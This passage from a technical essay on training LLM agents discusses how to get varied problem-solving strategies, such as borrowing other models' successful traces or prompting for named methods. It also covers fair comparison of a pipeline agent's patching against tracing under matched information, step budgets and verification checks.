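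*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has models reuse one another's attempts during training. It corrects for differences in their abilities and in how likely each would be to produce a given attempt. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) describes a more cautious method, which uses another model's verified success only when every attempt in the agent's own group fails.

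That rule makes sense when the agent is stuck, but it can't correct a mediocre strategy that sometimes works. In 94% of sets of eight patching attempts, at least one attempt passes, and the rule would then exclude another model's successful trace.

A borrowed strategy may also be beyond the agent's ability. When Lee and colleagues trained a model to look for several approaches, its accuracy improved mainly on problems where it could reach the answer with each approach. So if a stronger model succeeds by tracing, that shows tracing can work, but the agent's own success rate has to be measured from its own attempts.

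### Asking for different plans by name

The simplest way to get more varied strategies is to prompt for them. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) have a second model write several short prompts for each training problem. Each prompt names a different method but gives no calculations or answers. The model being trained makes a separate group of attempts under each prompt, and an extra term in the objective keeps any one strategy from dominating. Accuracy on mathematics, science and coding tests was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than with competing methods. Because the approach combines the prompts with the extra term, this figure doesn't show how much the prompts alone contribute.

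Lee and colleagues tested this more directly, without any training. They asked three models to solve problems with specified approaches, then compared sets of solutions of the same size. Sets that covered more approaches gave better results when the researchers selected an answer by majority vote or with a scoring model.

The agent may not follow the plan it receives. In the earlier example, the pipeline agent opened the upstream records but went back to patching in 80% of cases. If it did the same when asked to trace, 20% of requests would produce a real trace. The probability of getting at least one from eight requests would then be $1-0.8^8$, or 83%, much higher than the 8% for an agent that traces once in a hundred attempts. But the other attempts would be patches labelled as traces, and counting them would make tracing look much worse than it is. Moussa and colleagues avoid this by classifying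 each solution by the approach it used, not the one they requested.

Tracing can also only be among the alternatives if someone thinks of it. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, showing the model its earlier attempts or penalising similar ideas produced no clear gain, although the researchers stopped those trials early. Naming a specific alternative is probably more effective than asking the model to try something different, but whoever names the alternative then has to think of it.

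### What makes an alternative credible?

An available alternative can still be a poor standard. Before using it to criticise the agent's strategy, a developer should know that someone carried it out with the same information and budget as the agent, and that its result passed a check.

An untested plan may fail for reasons nobody foresaw. One plausible proposal in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* was to work out which parts of a text contributed most to a correct answer and train harder on those. When the system ran it, accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 48.0% for the unmodified method. But a failed run isn't always a fair test, because the system sometimes couldn't implement a promising idea correctly.

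The alternative has to use the same information the agent had, so that it doesn't benefit from hindsight as the computed shortest solutions do. It also has to have the same budget, because the budget can change which strategy wins. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared agents before and after reinforcement learning while varying the number of turns allowed. The trained agents were clearly better with many turns, but with few turns their advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. This may be partly because training had mainly improved recovery from mistakes, which takes turns. After a deliberately inserted error, the trained agent succeeded in 38.5% of coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original.

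The better strategy can depend on the step limit, so the comparison should use the limits the agent will face in practice. Suppose tracing takes 40 steps and patching takes 10. With a limit of 20 steps, tracing always fails and patching is the better choice. With a limit of 40 steps per attempt, tracing succeeds 80% of the time and a single patching attempt 30%. But 40 steps also allow four independent patching attempts, which have a 76% chance of at least one success. If the developer can restore the pipeline after each failure and the verifier can identify the successful patch, the two strategies are nearly equal.

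Finally, the alternative needs the same check as the agent's attempt. If the agent's patch has to pass the full test suite while the alternative only has to convince a reader, the difference in their scores may come from the checks rather than the strategies. One passing run is enough to show that a strategy can work, but showing that it works more often than the agent's takes as many runs as any other comparison of success rates.
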